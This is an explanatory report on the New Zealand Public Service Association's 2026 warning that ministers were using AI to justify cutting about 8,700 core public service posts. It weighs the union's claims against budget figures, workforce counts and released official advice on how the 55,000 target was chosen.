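# The New Zealand public service union's 2026 warning against using AI as an excuse for job cuts

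## What did the union say, and whom does it speak for?

On 4 June 2026 the Public Service Association (PSA), New Zealand's largest trade union, told the government to "stop using AI as an excuse to sack public servants". Sixteen days earlier, ministers had announced that the core public service, meaning the staff of government departments and ministries, would shrink by about 8,700 posts by mid-2029, and that AI would be one of the means. Fleur Fitzsimons, one of the union's two national secretaries, said in the statement that AI could make public servants more productive and that the union welcomed this. She called on ministers to slow down and use AI to make public servants "more productive, not more disposable".

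### The government and its departments

In June 2026, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon led a coalition of his centre-right National Party, the free-market ACT party and the nationalist New Zealand First. Two National ministers presented the plan, Finance Minister Nicola Willis and Paul Goldsmith. According to the National Party's *PM refreshes ministerial team* (2026), Luxon's April reshuffle gave Goldsmith both the public service and "digitising government", so one minister was now responsible for the size of the workforce and the technology it uses. An election was due on 7 November.

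The core public service does not include teachers, doctors, nurses, police or defence personnel, although they are publicly paid. Willis and Goldsmith left them out of the plan, as they explained in the National Party's *Public service to be overhauled* (2026). The plan covers the people who pay benefits, inspect cargo at the border and look after conservation land, along with the policy, legal, IT and personnel staff who support them. The ministers argued that this workforce had grown nearly three times as fast as the labour force between 2017 and 2023, with the back office growing faster than the front line. They said digital tools and fewer departments would free money for health, schools, infrastructure, defence and police.

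The Public Service Commission oversees the departments. Its head, the Public Service Commissioner Sir Brian Roche, appoints and employs their chief executives, reviews their performance and advises ministers on how to organise the departments. The Commission also publishes a count of the workforce every quarter. Departments negotiate with unions under authority that the Commissioner delegates to them, according to the Public Service Commission's *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* (2026). The Commission is therefore indirectly on the employer's side in negotiations with the PSA. Since 1 April 2026 it has also housed the Government Digital Delivery Agency, a unit of about 180 staff that leads government's use of digital technology.

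### What Fitzsimons claimed

Two events prompted the statement. The Maxim Institute, which Fitzsimons called a conservative think tank, published a paper the same day on the dangers of letting AI take over official decisions. On Friday 29 May, Parliament had passed a bill opening the way to automated decisions on welfare benefits. It used urgency, a procedure that shortens the usual stages of scrutiny.

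Fitzsimons presented the Maxim Institute's *Algorithmic Government* as unexpected support, a sign that even conservatives were now saying what the union had been saying. That seems fair on the use of AI in decisions about people's rights, but the paper offers less support on jobs. The practical steps in the institute's summary of the paper include a public register of government AI systems and a requirement that officials record their own judgement before they see a machine's recommendation. These steps cover how officials use AI but not how many officials there should be.

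The statement is short, but it contains several claims that could be true or false independently of one another:

- Ministers are using AI as an excuse for job cuts that they decided on for other reasons.
- No country has evidence that AI can replace public servants on the scale of the New Zealand plan.
- The government is "gutting IT teams" at the moment when departments need them to bring AI in. It has also failed to produce a proper roadmap for AI or to train the workforce.
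- Automated decisions about welfare are dangerous. Fitzsimons cited Robodebt, the Australian scheme in which a government computer system raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients.
- Automation in welfare, justice and health threatens Māori in particular, because decisions in those fields fall on them disproportionately. Fitzsimons called Māori data "taonga", a treasure. She said that the push for automation endangered Māori control over it, along with the government's duties under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown.

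The word "excuse" appears only in the heading. In the body of the statement, Fitzsimons said that sacking 8,700 workers "and hoping AI fills the gap" was a gamble with public services. Calling AI an excuse implies that ministers set the number of jobs for financial or political reasons and then used AI as a modern-sounding justification, so it hardly matters to them whether the technology works. Calling the plan a gamble implies that ministers really do expect AI to take over the work, and whether it can is then nearly the whole question. Both accusations could be true if ministers picked the number first and then counted on AI to make it bearable. The union probably meant this, since it had already spent two weeks attacking the target as arbitrary. Checking the first accusation would require records of how ministers arrived at the number, and checking the second would require evidence of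 how AI performs in real offices.

The union's claim about other countries also changed. In written answers of 20 May, which make up most of Waatea News' *A Wrecking Ball Through the Public Service* (2026), the union said that no government anywhere "has replaced workers at this scale with AI". A single counter-example would disprove that. By 4 June the union was saying that no country has evidence that AI *can* do this. A minister could accept the May claim and reply that somebody has to go first. The June claim is harder to dismiss, because answering it requires a reason to expect success. Waatea News' *AI Welfare Law Sparks Democracy Fears as New Report Sounds Alarm*, which reports the union's June statement, gives a third version, that there is no international evidence that AI can replace large numbers of public sector workers while services stay as good and as accountable. This version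 is the most useful, since any government can cut staff and the dispute is over what happens afterwards.

In all three versions, the union held ministers to a harder test than their own plan did. Fitzsimons measured AI against all 8,700 posts, whereas Willis and Goldsmith had said the reductions would come through digitisation, department mergers, simpler processes and natural attrition (not replacing people who leave). AI was to account for some of the reductions, but they did not say how much. The union offered no survey of other countries. On the day of the announcement it said "Just ask the experts" without naming any.

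The union gave readers more to check for some of its remaining claims than for others. Fitzsimons gave no figure for her claim about IT staff. The PSA's response to the Budget, *A black budget built on human misery* (2026), had mentioned 1,000 data and digital experts lost from hospitals, but the plan doesn't cover hospital staff because they are outside the core public service. On welfare, she could point to a specific law. Louise Upston, the social development minister, had already partly answered that claim. Three days before the statement, Newstalk ZB's *Proposed law could see AI determining people's benefit payments* (2026) reported Upston as saying that the new system would cut unnecessary manual processing and would not use generative AI, the kind that writes text. On Māori data, Fitzsimons named no system that had caused harm, so her claim is best read as a warning about where automation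 leads.

### How old the argument was

The union made its central complaint on 19 May, the day of the announcement, in two releases in the name of Duane Leo. He leads the union jointly with Fitzsimons, as Inside Government reported when she was appointed. In the first release, published before Willis gave her speech, the PSA said that she was using digitisation and AI "as a justification for sacking thousands of workers", and that tying AI to "an arbitrary headcount target" turned technology into a threat rather than a tool. After the speech the PSA repeated this and added that AI "will not fill the gap". The union had therefore accused the government of using AI as a pretext, and of gambling on it, sixteen days before the June statement. Neither release mentioned IT teams, automated welfare decisions or Māori data. Fitzsimons added those in June, after the welfare bill and the Maxim paper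 had given her reason to.

By then the union had been developing its position on AI for nearly two years, and it was friendlier to the technology than the June heading might suggest. *Shaping the digital revolution in the public interest and for workers*, an article published in the PSA's journal some time after June 2024, listed uses that the union thought could benefit public services. Automated systems could grant compliance certificates for councils, decide which patients hospitals treat first, and classify prison inmates. Chatbots could answer basic queries. The union wrote that all of this could free staff for higher-value work.

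The same article insisted that humans "must still be the final decision makers". This seems to conflict with a list of decisions for machines to make, and the union did not explain how to reconcile the two. It mentioned risks to jobs in a passage that gave as much space to privacy, surveillance and the pace of work. It objected mainly to the Cabinet's June 2024 decision to take a "light touch" approach, which left AI to be regulated under existing human rights, privacy and consumer law. It wanted safeguards, and a say for the staff who would have to use the tools.

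In April 2025 the union published the results of a survey of its members in the PSA's *Worker involvement critical in developing AI for the good of Aotearoa* (2025) (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand). The survey covered more than 900 members, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025). Of those who answered, 55% said that their workplace already used AI. Among those who used AI, 94% had taken it up on their own initiative, but only 12% of respondents had received any training in it. Asked about their own work, 81% said that AI helped them do parts of it more effectively and 77% said that it saved them time. They showed little concern about losing their roles to AI and worried more about surveillance, discrimination in recruitment and public trust.

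The union therefore demanded that employers work out safeguards with staff and unions, that everyone whose organisation uses AI get training, and that the government consult widely, including with Māori, on a national AI strategy. RNZ reported that the union also called for regulation like that in other countries. At the same time, the union launched a booklet, *AI for Good*. RNZ's *The positives of AI according to the PSA* (2025) described it as a list of ten benefits for workers and expressed some surprise that it came from a union. The union described the booklet more cautiously, as ten perspectives from leading thinkers, urging wider consultation to protect workers.

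None of the three demands was about the number of jobs. Job numbers were not the issue in March 2026 either, when a manager at Health NZ, the national health agency, threatened to discipline mental health staff in one district for writing patient notes with free tools such as ChatGPT. In the PSA's *Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*, Fitzsimons said staff had turned to the tools because they were under enormous pressure. Jobs became an issue in May, when ministers put AI and a headcount target into the same plan. This counts against the suspicion that the union dislikes the technology and went looking for reasons to oppose it. Its call for a strategy that "maximises the benefits" of AI and limits the harm appears in the journal article and, almost word for word, in the releases of 19 May.

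Ministers could, however, use the union's own survey to argue for fewer staff. If AI saves time for three-quarters of the people who answered, a department could in principle do the same work with fewer of them. "More productive, not more disposable" is partly a demand about who benefits from the saved hours. The union wants the same number of staff to do more because, it said in its answers of 20 May, a growing and ageing population will need more from public services. Ministers want at least part of the gain as savings to spend elsewhere. Testing the software can show how large the gain is, but it can't settle how the gain should be used. The survey is weak evidence even of the gain's size, since it reports what a union's members said about tools that nearly all the users among them had chosen for themselves.

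### Whose jobs are at stake

The PSA is an interested party, because its members could lose their jobs under the plan and it could lose members, whose fees fund it. It openly describes its purpose as influencing politics and the economy "in the interests of our membership".

The PSA says it represents more than 95,000 workers. *Union membership return report 2025* (2025), the official count by New Zealand's business and employment ministry (MBIE), gives 435,110 union members nationwide in March 2025, so more than a fifth of them belong to the PSA. Most PSA members do not work in the departments that ministers want to shrink. *Meeting with Public Service Association* (2023), a briefing for Willis when she was minister for the public service, put membership at 86,825 in April 2023, with about 40% in the public service and 25% in health. The plan does not affect members at Health NZ, where the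 union has since counted more than 26,000, or in local government, where its magazine, *Te Mahinga Ora* (2025), gives 12,000.

Forty per cent of the 2023 membership is roughly 35,000 people. Goldsmith put the core public service at more than 65,000 that year, so perhaps half of it belonged to the union. This is a rough estimate because official staffing figures usually count two half-time workers as one, while a union counts them as two. Still, it means the PSA can speak with some authority about conditions inside the departments, and a large share of the people who would lose their jobs are its members.

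The PSA's reports of its members' views need to be read with some care. On 20 May it told Waatea News that members were "exhausted, anxious and angry" and that one in three was thinking of going to Australia. Its release about its own survey that month was titled *One In Four Public Service Workers Thinking Of Leaving NZ*. The two figures may come from different questions or different groups of members, but the union did not say so to Waatea.

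The PSA was also campaigning against the government by the time Fitzsimons spoke. In its response to the Budget, it had said that "this government has to go" and urged people to "vote for change". Three weeks after the June statement, in the PSA's *Poll* (2026), it launched an election campaign to change the government and asked the next one for five things, including a promise not to use AI "to simply cut roles". In August, Fitzsimons said in the PSA's *ACT wants public service to be a bad employer* (2026) that the union would urge voters to change the government on 7 November.

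## What did the government plan to cut, and what part did AI have in it?

Willis announced the plan on 19 May 2026 in a speech to Business North Harbour, an association of Auckland firms. Nine days later she presented the Budget that funded it. *Willis' public service cuts to save $2.4b, 8700 jobs to go* (Coughlan, Ensor and Pearse, 2026) reported her target as no more than 55,000 full-time equivalent (FTE) posts by July 2029. Departments had 63,657 in December 2025, so meeting the target meant cutting about 8,700. Goldsmith called the target "in-principle".

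The ministers also wanted fewer departments, and digital systems for both the public and the back office. AI was part of the digital goal. According to 1News' *Thousands of public service jobs to go, major Govt shake-up announced*, Willis said the Government Chief Digital Officer would oversee moving personnel, payroll and case-management systems to the cloud, and would make AI "a basic expectation for all public entities". She asked departments to propose merging services they offer the public and to report quarterly on their progress towards the target. She did not say how many departments would remain. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that she gave no plan for deciding who would lose their jobs.

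### The budget cuts

Willis planned to speed up the changes by giving departments less money. Most agencies would lose 2% of their operating budgets in 2026/27 and a further 5% in each of the following two years. She estimated the savings at NZ$2.4 billion over four years.

New Zealand Treasury's *Budget at a Glance* (2026) divides the savings into $424 million and $2 billion. The $424 million comes from the 2% cut, and agencies had already worked out roughly where to find it. The Ministry for Primary Industries, for example, expected to save on contracts, property, digital services and support functions. The $2 billion comes from the two later cuts, for which New Zealand Treasury's *Summary of Initiatives* (2026) lists an amount for each agency but not what the agency would stop doing. More than four-fifths of the savings therefore depended on decisions that nobody had yet announced.

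But ministers had already committed the money. New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026) counts all of the savings in the 2026 Budget, which combined $3.8 billion a year of new spending with $1.7 billion a year of savings and extra revenue. The net cost was $2.1 billion a year, under the government's limit of $2.4 billion. Without the cuts to agency budgets, which average $597 million a year, the net cost would have been about $2.7 billion. A later finance minister who dropped the plan would have to replace those savings, whether or not AI had done what Willis hoped.

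The budget cuts add up to about 12%, and the staff cut is 13.7% (8,700 of 63,700). The budget savings do not all come from the wages of those 8,700 posts, partly because the two cuts fall on some different organisations. The Ministry for Culture and Heritage shares its savings with the New Zealand Symphony Orchestra and the Royal New Zealand Ballet, whose staff are not core public servants. Some of the savings in tertiary education come from tuition subsidies. The total amounts are still similar: going by the Commission's spending figures, the average salary is about $103,000, so 8,700 posts cost about $900 million a year, and the budget cuts reach about $890 million a year from 2028/29.

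Agencies exempt from the budget cuts can still lose staff. Willis exempted the prison service (Corrections), the child protection ministry (Oranga Tamariki), the ministries of justice, health and education, and several smaller agencies. The exemption does not cover the education ministry's tertiary work. The Treasury said in a footnote that the core departments on this list "will be part of the reduction in full-time equivalents".

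### One in seven, one in four and 10,000

The union used three different figures for the size of the cut within two days. The first was "up to 10,000", in a release the PSA issued before Willis spoke. The PSA had heard that the target would be a workforce of about 1% of the population, or 55,000 based on a projected population of 5.5 million. It did not give its starting figure. A loss of 10,000 implies a workforce of 65,000, and departments last had more staff than that in March 2024.

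After the speech the PSA switched to "about one in seven", which is 8,700 out of 63,700, rounded up slightly. This is the fairest of the three figures, and Fitzsimons used it again on Budget day. It may be a little low, because Willis measured from December 2025 and the workforce had grown to 64,535 by the end of March 2026. Reaching 55,000 from that level would mean losing about 9,500 posts, slightly below the union's first figure.

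On 20 May the union told Waatea News that "nearly one in four workers at the agencies in scope" would be sacked. It did not explain how it reached that figure, but the figure is easy to reproduce by assuming that the exempt agencies lose no posts. Charity Data's *Public Sector Workforce Intelligence*, a website that republishes Commission figures, lists 10,908 posts at Corrections and 4,736 at the Ministry of Justice in June 2025. The other large exempt agencies bring the total to roughly 25,000, which leaves fewer than 39,000 posts elsewhere. Cutting 8,700 of those would remove about 22%, or slightly more if the smaller exempt agencies were also excluded.

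The union seems to have applied much the same fraction to individual departments. It told Waatea News that the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, would lose 2,000 workers, which is 23% of the ministry's June 2025 staff. Willis had announced no such figure, so the union was presenting its own projection as the government's plan.

The Treasury's footnote, published eight days later, contradicted the assumption behind "one in four", but the assumption could still turn out to be close to the truth. Corrections, the Ministry of Education and Oranga Tamariki together added more than 900 posts in the year to June 2026. If the exempt agencies stay the same size, the rest will have to lose nearly a quarter of their staff for the total to reach 55,000, and more if the exempt agencies keep growing.

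### The ministers' case

Willis and Goldsmith began with the growth of the workforce. In their joint statement, which the National Party published, Goldsmith said that the public service had grown from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023. The increase was nearly 40% in six years under a Labour-led government. He accepted that the Covid pandemic had made some of this growth necessary, but objected that the staff had stayed after the pandemic ended. He also said that administration could not keep growing faster than the economy that paid for it.

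The claim that the back office grew fastest is harder to check, because the Public Service Commission sorts staff by occupation and not by whether they serve the public. Its figures for one group give the claim some support. "Information professionals", who include data analysts, project managers and advisers outside policy work, reached a record 14.9% of the workforce in 2023. The share fell for two years and has since risen to 15.0%, partly because the Commission reclassified some jobs.

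Interest.co.nz's *Public Service transformation* reports that when Willis was asked why she had chosen 55,000, she said staff numbers had been at or below 1% of the population in 22 of the past 33 years, including years under Labour. By that measure, 1% is towards the upper end of the usual range, so the target is less severe than "historic norm" might suggest. But a ratio to population is a poor guide to how many staff departments need, because it doesn't reflect the work Parliament has asked them to do. The list of papers in New Zealand Treasury's *Public Service Transformation* (2026) shows that officials had been advising on a staffing cap since at least February.

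Willis also argued that the government had too many departments. She counted 39 that administer lines in the Budget, while Finland has about 12 departments, Australia 16 and Britain 24. Australia is a weak comparison because its states run much of what a New Zealand department does. Finland is a better one because it has a single national government and a population close to New Zealand's. In the Otago Daily Times article *Think tank supports cuts, union fears loss of crucial services*, Oliver Hartwich, who directs a public policy think tank, called the plan "precisely right" and complained of 82 ministerial portfolios and too much duplication. As an example of duplication, Luxon cited departments that each run their own IT and accounts payable.

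The government's model for mergers was a new ministry for cities, environment, regions and transport, due to open on 1 July 2026. According to Moir's *$2.4b savings in public service job cull, says govt*, Chris Bishop, the minister overseeing it, said the savings would take years to appear. Bishop wanted the merger mainly to make central government a better partner for local councils. Chris Hipkins, the Labour leader, replied that some of the biggest departments were also the most bureaucratic.

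Willis also gave the government's finances as a reason for the cuts, pointing to rising public debt and an interest bill of about $9 billion a year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New Zealand plans to cut public service jobs to save NZ$2.4bil* (2026). Chris Lynch Media's *Budget 2026* reports that on Budget day the Treasury forecast that net debt would peak at 46.1% of national output in 2027/28 and that the budget would return to surplus a year later. The savings from departments allow ministers to spend more elsewhere with less borrowing, rather than going towards repaying debt. According to the New Zealand Treasury, new spending averages $1,460 million a year for health, $503 million for education, $388 million for defence and intelligence and $269 million for law and order. The $597 million from departments covers less than a quarter of that total, but someone who would rather fund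 nurses than policy advisers could reasonably support moving the money.

Finally, the ministers were counting on natural attrition for part of the reduction, which is more plausible than the union's talk of mass sackings suggests. Charity Data gives a turnover rate of 15.6% in 2025, or nearly 10,000 departures a year. Over three years, departments could lose 8,700 posts by leaving about three in ten of those vacancies unfilled. If the exempt agencies cut no posts, the other departments would have to leave about half of their vacancies unfilled, which is much harder. The turnover figure may also include people who lost their jobs or moved to another department, in which case attrition would remove fewer posts. And people don't necessarily resign from the jobs a department can most easily do without. Luxon accepted that attrition would not be enough, saying, "Yes, there will be job losses over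 time."

The parties disagreed less about shrinking the public service than their language suggested. Labour had proposed its own 2% cut in late 2023, which Hipkins said would have come from vacant posts. He had "no problem" with a more integrated public service that used more technology, but he objected to the "arbitrary" target and the loss of front-line staff he thought it would cause. ACT leader David Seymour welcomed the plan and said his party had campaigned for faster cuts.

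### Two years of cuts and a workforce as large as before

The government had been cutting jobs since it took office on 27 November 2023, and Willis told reporters after the speech that it was now "doubling down". But the core public service was about as large in early 2026 as just before the change of government. The Public Service Commission's quarterly counts show how its size changed in between.

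| End of | Posts (FTE) | |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 63,117 | |
| September 2023 | 64,222 | last count before the change of government |
| December 2023 | 65,699 | peak |
| June 2025 | 62,654 | low point |
| December 2025 | 63,657 | Willis's starting point |
| March 2026 | 64,535 | last count before the speech |
| June 2026 | 63,912 | |

Departments were still growing when the government changed. Ministers cite a workforce of more than 65,000 as Labour's legacy, but that count was taken a month into their own term, although most of the hiring behind it must have begun earlier. By March 2026, the workforce was 1.8% smaller than at that peak but about 300 larger than in September 2023. The Commission warns that numbers tend to rise in the second half of the calendar year and fall in the first, so it is safer to compare the same month in different years. The workforce had 795 more posts in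 June 2026 than in June 2023, but that comparison includes Labour's last five months of growth.

NZ Herald's *Public sector job cuts* listed nearly 400 jobs going at the Ministry for Primary Industries in the first round, a tenth of its staff, and 455 at the Department of Internal Affairs, most of them because a water reform programme was ending. Scoop's *PSA Slams Minister For Crowing Over Making Experienced Public Service Workers Redundant* gave the union's October 2025 response to figures showing 1,533 redundancies in a year, at a cost of $80.4 million. The workforce shrank by only 883 in the year to June 2025. Departments were hiring other people while they made those redundancies, and redundancy counts leave out vacant posts that departments abolish.

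The exact number of jobs lost is unknown. In a reply to an October 2025 information request, published on the Ministry of Justice's website, the responding agency said it had a count of redundancies in the core public service but not of jobs abolished across the public sector. That count excludes some of the best-known cuts, which were at bodies outside the core, such as the workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe. It also excludes cuts to contractors, who are not employees. Departments reduced their operating spending on contractors and consultants from $912 million in 2022/23 to $353 million in 2024/25, but it later rose to $442 million.

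From mid-2025 the public service grew despite cuts to back-office jobs. In the year to June 2026, Corrections added 356 posts, largely for prison officers, and the Ministry of Education added 350, mainly to support children with learning needs. Inland Revenue added 349, most of them to chase unpaid tax, and the Ministry of Social Development added 309. Ministers had funded much of this growth, in line with their wish to favour the front line. Meeting the target of 55,000 therefore requires them to reverse an increase that their own priorities helped to cause.

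### The examples of AI

Willis said the public service had been "dangerously slow" to take up digital tools and AI, and had been "scared of AI" for too long. The Public Service Commission had made a milder version of this complaint in April, when it told Goldsmith that the uptake of new technology was "slow and uncoordinated" and cited AI as a major example. Willis's criticism therefore had official support, but her examples of what AI could do were less substantial.

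The example she used in the speech was an AI scribe for hospital emergency departments. *AI scribe to speed up emergency care for patients* (New Zealand National Party, 2025) describes a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical notes and referral letters. The health minister announced in October 2025 that 1,000 doctors and other front-line staff would get it, so that they could spend more time with patients. The scribe is a good example of AI saving time, but hospital staff are not covered by the planned cuts, and the scribe was meant to let doctors treat more people, which is the use of AI that the union says it supports.

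When asked about AI afterwards, the ministers described how it was used in their own offices. The Spinoff's *Nicola Willis cuts jobs, loves AI, hates NZ First* (2026) reports that Willis said she had encouraged her staff to use the tools and was impressed by the results. Goldsmith said he asked Microsoft's Copilot for the arguments for and against a proposal, and that it raised points he had not considered. Policy advisers do similar work, and policy teams are part of the back office that ministers wanted to shrink. But Goldsmith described using Copilot as a way to start thinking, and did not suggest that it had replaced anyone's advice.

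Luxon's examples were closer to the everyday work of the departments. He said that house buyers faced a convoluted process to prove their identity and income, which the government could automate. He also described a hypothetical mother trying to work out her family tax credits while one of her children needed glasses. He had recently visited Singapore and cited it as a country that was applying AI better. His examples involve large volumes of routine work, where automation could plausibly save many hours of staff time. But they may not need AI, since ordinary software can match an income record to an application. Luxon did not estimate how many posts were involved.

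In the Budget, the Treasury expected agencies to make the later savings by merging back-office functions, giving up property, scaling back lower-value programmes and cutting posts. The list did not include AI, although the Treasury described the wider aim as a "digitally-enabled" public service. The Budget also set aside $2.1 million for a one-year pilot of AI and machine learning in school qualifications. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority, another body outside the core public service, would run the pilot.

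Some reporters nevertheless treated AI as central to the plan. Ellis (2026) wrote in *Politics Blog* that Willis would save the $2.4 billion by telling departments "to replace staff with AI". Willis, quoted in the same post, was more careful, saying that the public service needed modern tools so that its "very smart people" could make the best use of their time.

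## Was AI the reason for the cuts or a justification for them?

The PSA called AI an "excuse" in the heading of *Government Cuts* (2026). If it was, ministers must have chosen how many posts to cut before anyone estimated how much of the work AI could do, and they would have made the cuts even if AI had not existed. There would probably also be no document linking particular AI systems to the posts due to be cut.

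The government has since released much of the advice behind the plan. The Treasury published its papers on 10 September 2026. The broadcaster RNZ had been asking for the advice since June, and its *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) reported on 16 documents on 1 October. The papers largely support the union's view of how ministers chose the number. But they count against the idea that AI was only rhetoric, because Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, had included AI in his plans nine months before the announcement and later used it to argue for a deeper cut.

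### How ministers arrived at 55,000

The Treasury was working on cuts to agency budgets a year before Willis's speech, according to the dates in its *Key Documents Portfolio* (2026), an index of the advice behind the Budget. The earliest paper listed, from 9 May 2025, is about the "approach to baseline savings", a baseline being the yearly operating money that an agency can count on. A paper of 19 June 2025 deals with "implementing fiscal discipline" through cuts to baselines. By 2 October, the Treasury was advising on how to combine those cuts with a reorganisation of the public service. None of the titles mentions AI or digital technology, though titles are weak evidence of what officials discussed.

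The first record of Roche's reorganisation dates from August 2025, when he was developing a model that would merge 42 agencies into between 15 and 20 within three to five years, with shared technology and "a lot more AI". Before he met Luxon, Willis and Bishop to discuss it, he pointed out that ministers had asked him for this. RNZ reports no target for staff numbers from that stage, and officials forecast that the workforce would grow by 4% in 2026, partly because of the government's own priorities.

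In November, officials discussed shrinking the workforce to 57,400. They warned that the public service had not shrunk by that much since the reforms of the early 1990s, and that a cut that large would put front-line services at risk. They also advised that a cap on staff numbers sent a clear signal but, used alone, could lower the quality of services and lead to failures of regulation. They thought that controlling agencies' money was a better way to shrink them. In February 2026 the Treasury was still advising Judith Collins, Goldsmith's predecessor, on a cap.

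By April the goal was 60,000 by 2029, a gentler cut than the one officials had discussed in November. Goldsmith, new to the portfolio, then told them to "think about 55,000 as a starting point". They replied that 55,000 could worsen the risks to performance and advised him to allow more time, perhaps until 2031. But within days Roche told Goldsmith that he supported both 55,000 and the 2029 deadline, and that the Commission remained open to a lower number.

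RNZ dates Goldsmith's instruction to April but also to three weeks before the Budget, which would be early May. April is more likely, since Roche wrote his letter that month and the Treasury lists a 28 April Cabinet paper on the plan.

The last change accounted for more than half of the cut that Willis announced, since a target of 60,000 would have meant losing about 3,700 posts instead of 8,700. Goldsmith and Roche made that decision within a few weeks. The minister had changed, but RNZ found no new assessment of AI behind the decision.

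The 55,000 figure is easy to explain without considering what AI can do. Willis had defended it as 1% of the population, and Roche did the same the day after the speech, in Newstalk ZB's *'We're up for the challenge'* (2026). RNZ describes 55,000 as the size of the public service in 2017, but Goldsmith's figure for that year was about 47,000. On his figure, cutting to 55,000 would return the public service to roughly its 2017 share of the population rather than its 2017 size.

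It is less clear who first recommended the ratio. On 20 May a member of the public asked Willis what advice she had received that public servants should be limited to 1% of the population. Seven weeks later, Willis (2026) passed the request to Goldsmith, writing that he also held any information she had on the subject.

Officials had by then at least estimated what technology might save, but that is different from estimating how many people's work a machine can take over. The Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding advice and modelling underpinning estimated digital cost savings* includes a government digital plan from October 2025, although the Commission warned that the modelling it released might not match the figures that went to Cabinet. RNZ found scores of pages on the case for 60,000 or 55,000, but little detailed modelling of how to carry out the cuts, what they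 would save or what more AI would cost.

Ministers did not offer such an estimate in public either. In the week of the announcement, the Labour MP Reuben Davidson asked Goldsmith which roles AI would replace. According to Interest.co.nz's *As the Government sheds public servants and develops an AI workforce plan*, Goldsmith answered that the government would work through this over the next three years. Davidson also asked for evidence that AI could safely do public service jobs at scale. Goldsmith said this depended on the role and that agencies were already using AI in some circumstances. In February, the government's chief digital officer, Paul James, had said AI would "absolutely" bring costs down, but that this would take a while and there was not yet much data on the savings.

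Goldsmith's answer would be reasonable for a trial, since nobody can list in advance every job a new tool will change, but it is harder to accept when the total and the date are fixed. If ministers had based the 8,700 figure on the work AI could take over, Goldsmith would have been able to name at least some of the roles.

### Would ministers have cut without AI?

As the Associated Press reported in Newsday, the last National government capped public sector jobs, and Labour removed the cap in 2018, arguing that agencies had got round it by spending more on contractors and consultants. Large cuts were also under discussion when the present coalition formed. In December 2023, Victoria University of Wellington's *Return of the 'consultocracy'* described one estimate of about 6,500 job losses, while ACT's David Seymour had given an "absolute top" figure of 15,000. In its final policy, the coalition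 promised only to start reducing public spending, including on consultants. After two years of cuts, the workforce was about as large as before.

Some supporters of the plan said they would have gone ahead without AI. The broadcaster du Plessis-Allan (2026), in *AI is just a distraction in the public service discussion*, argued that numbers had to fall "with or without AI" because there were 16,000 more public servants than nine years earlier and services had not improved. In her view, nobody who uses AI believes it will replace even a tenth of the 8,700 jobs. She blamed the confusion on Willis, who had set out three expectations together (mergers, a cap and the adoption of AI). Journalists had seized on AI and asked ministers what they would do with it, and du Plessis-Allan wrote that many weren't sure.

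Her column is opinion, and her estimate of what AI can do is no better supported than Willis's optimism. But the column shows that someone could support the whole cut and think AI had nothing to do with it.

Some cut was coming anyway, as the savings work of 2025, National's earlier cap and the two previous rounds of cuts indicate. It is less clear whether ministers would have cut as much, and as fast, without AI. Roche thought ordinary measures could not meet the target. In Interest.co.nz's *Inside the 'once in 40 year opportunity to redesign and reinvent'*, he said that the public service could not "keep cutting the costs" and had to innovate instead, with technology "at the heart". If ministers believed him, AI may have made them confident enough to choose 55,000 over 60,000. The released advice doesn't settle this, because Roche made his argument about AI after Goldsmith had named the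 number.

Another problem with the word "excuse" is that an excuse normally hides the real reason, whereas Willis spoke openly about debt, the growth of the workforce, the number of departments and the cost of running them. In the statement that the National Party published, she listed greater use of AI as one aim of the overhaul, alongside fewer departments and "significant savings". AI served to explain who would do the work once the staff had gone, so ministers could use it to promise savings and better services at the same time.

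Employers in other countries have had stronger reasons than Willis to disguise why they were cutting jobs. A company that blames AI can avoid admitting that business is poor, whereas Willis was announcing her savings as an achievement. In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that companies were not yet replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were presenting ordinary layoffs, such as those that follow overhiring, as good news for investors. A month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some firms were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he added that AI was displacing some jobs. These were judgements about motive, not counts of false claims. They make the union's suspicion reasonable, but they are not evidence about Willis.

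### Which posts, and which systems?

Since 2024 the government had told the public that it was aiming its job cuts at the back office. Officials advised in late 2025 that back-office staff outnumbered front-line staff by 4,500. If every post counts as one or the other, there were roughly 34,000 back-office posts and 29,500 on the front line. Taking all 8,700 cuts from the back office would then remove about a quarter of it. Roche expected that the cuts in some places would have to be deeper still, to make room for growth on the front line.

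The Commission told ministers that many back-office staff support the front line indirectly, so cutting their jobs carelessly could harm services and slow "the uptake of new technology". Slower uptake could undermine the plan, which relies on new technology to make up for lost staff.

An agency can know which occupations to shrink without knowing which systems will do their work. On 28 May, Budget day, several agencies received the same six questions under the Official Information Act, which requires government bodies to release documents or give a lawful reason for refusing. The questions probably came from the opposition, since one reply is addressed to the Labour Party's research office. They included a request for any business case, modelling or analysis since September 2025 on using AI, automation or digital tools to replace or reduce roles.

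The children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki (2026), replied that it had done no such work. It also had no document showing expected job losses or defining which of its roles were front-line for the Budget. Its answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because Willis had exempted the ministry from the budget cuts, so it had less reason to plan any. The New Zealand Defence Force (2026) had produced no analysis either, but it is outside the 55,000 target.

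In its reply, *Request for information regarding Budget 2026* (2026), Whaikaha, the Ministry of Disabled People, said that no analysis of AI replacing roles existed, that it had identified no job reductions from its use of AI, and that it was using AI "to support staff, not replace them". It wanted staff to spend less time on repetitive tasks and more on policy advice, monitoring and accessibility. This is close to the use of AI that the PSA says it welcomes.

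Yet the same ministry had mentioned AI when it proposed savings. It gave the Treasury three options for the Budget, and released summaries of the two that ministers did not choose. In one, which the ministry preferred, it would save nothing. In the other, it would save $187,000 a year, or $748,000 over four years. Both summaries use identical wording to describe how the ministry would "optimise" its workforce through operational efficiency and by "realising the investment in AI", and would reassess roles as people left. Because the wording is the same whether the ministry saved nothing or $748,000, it cannot be the basis for either figure. AI had become part of the standard language of a savings bid. One small ministry doesn't prove that others did the same, but this is the closest example in the released papers of AI being used as the union alleged, and officials wrote it, not ministers.

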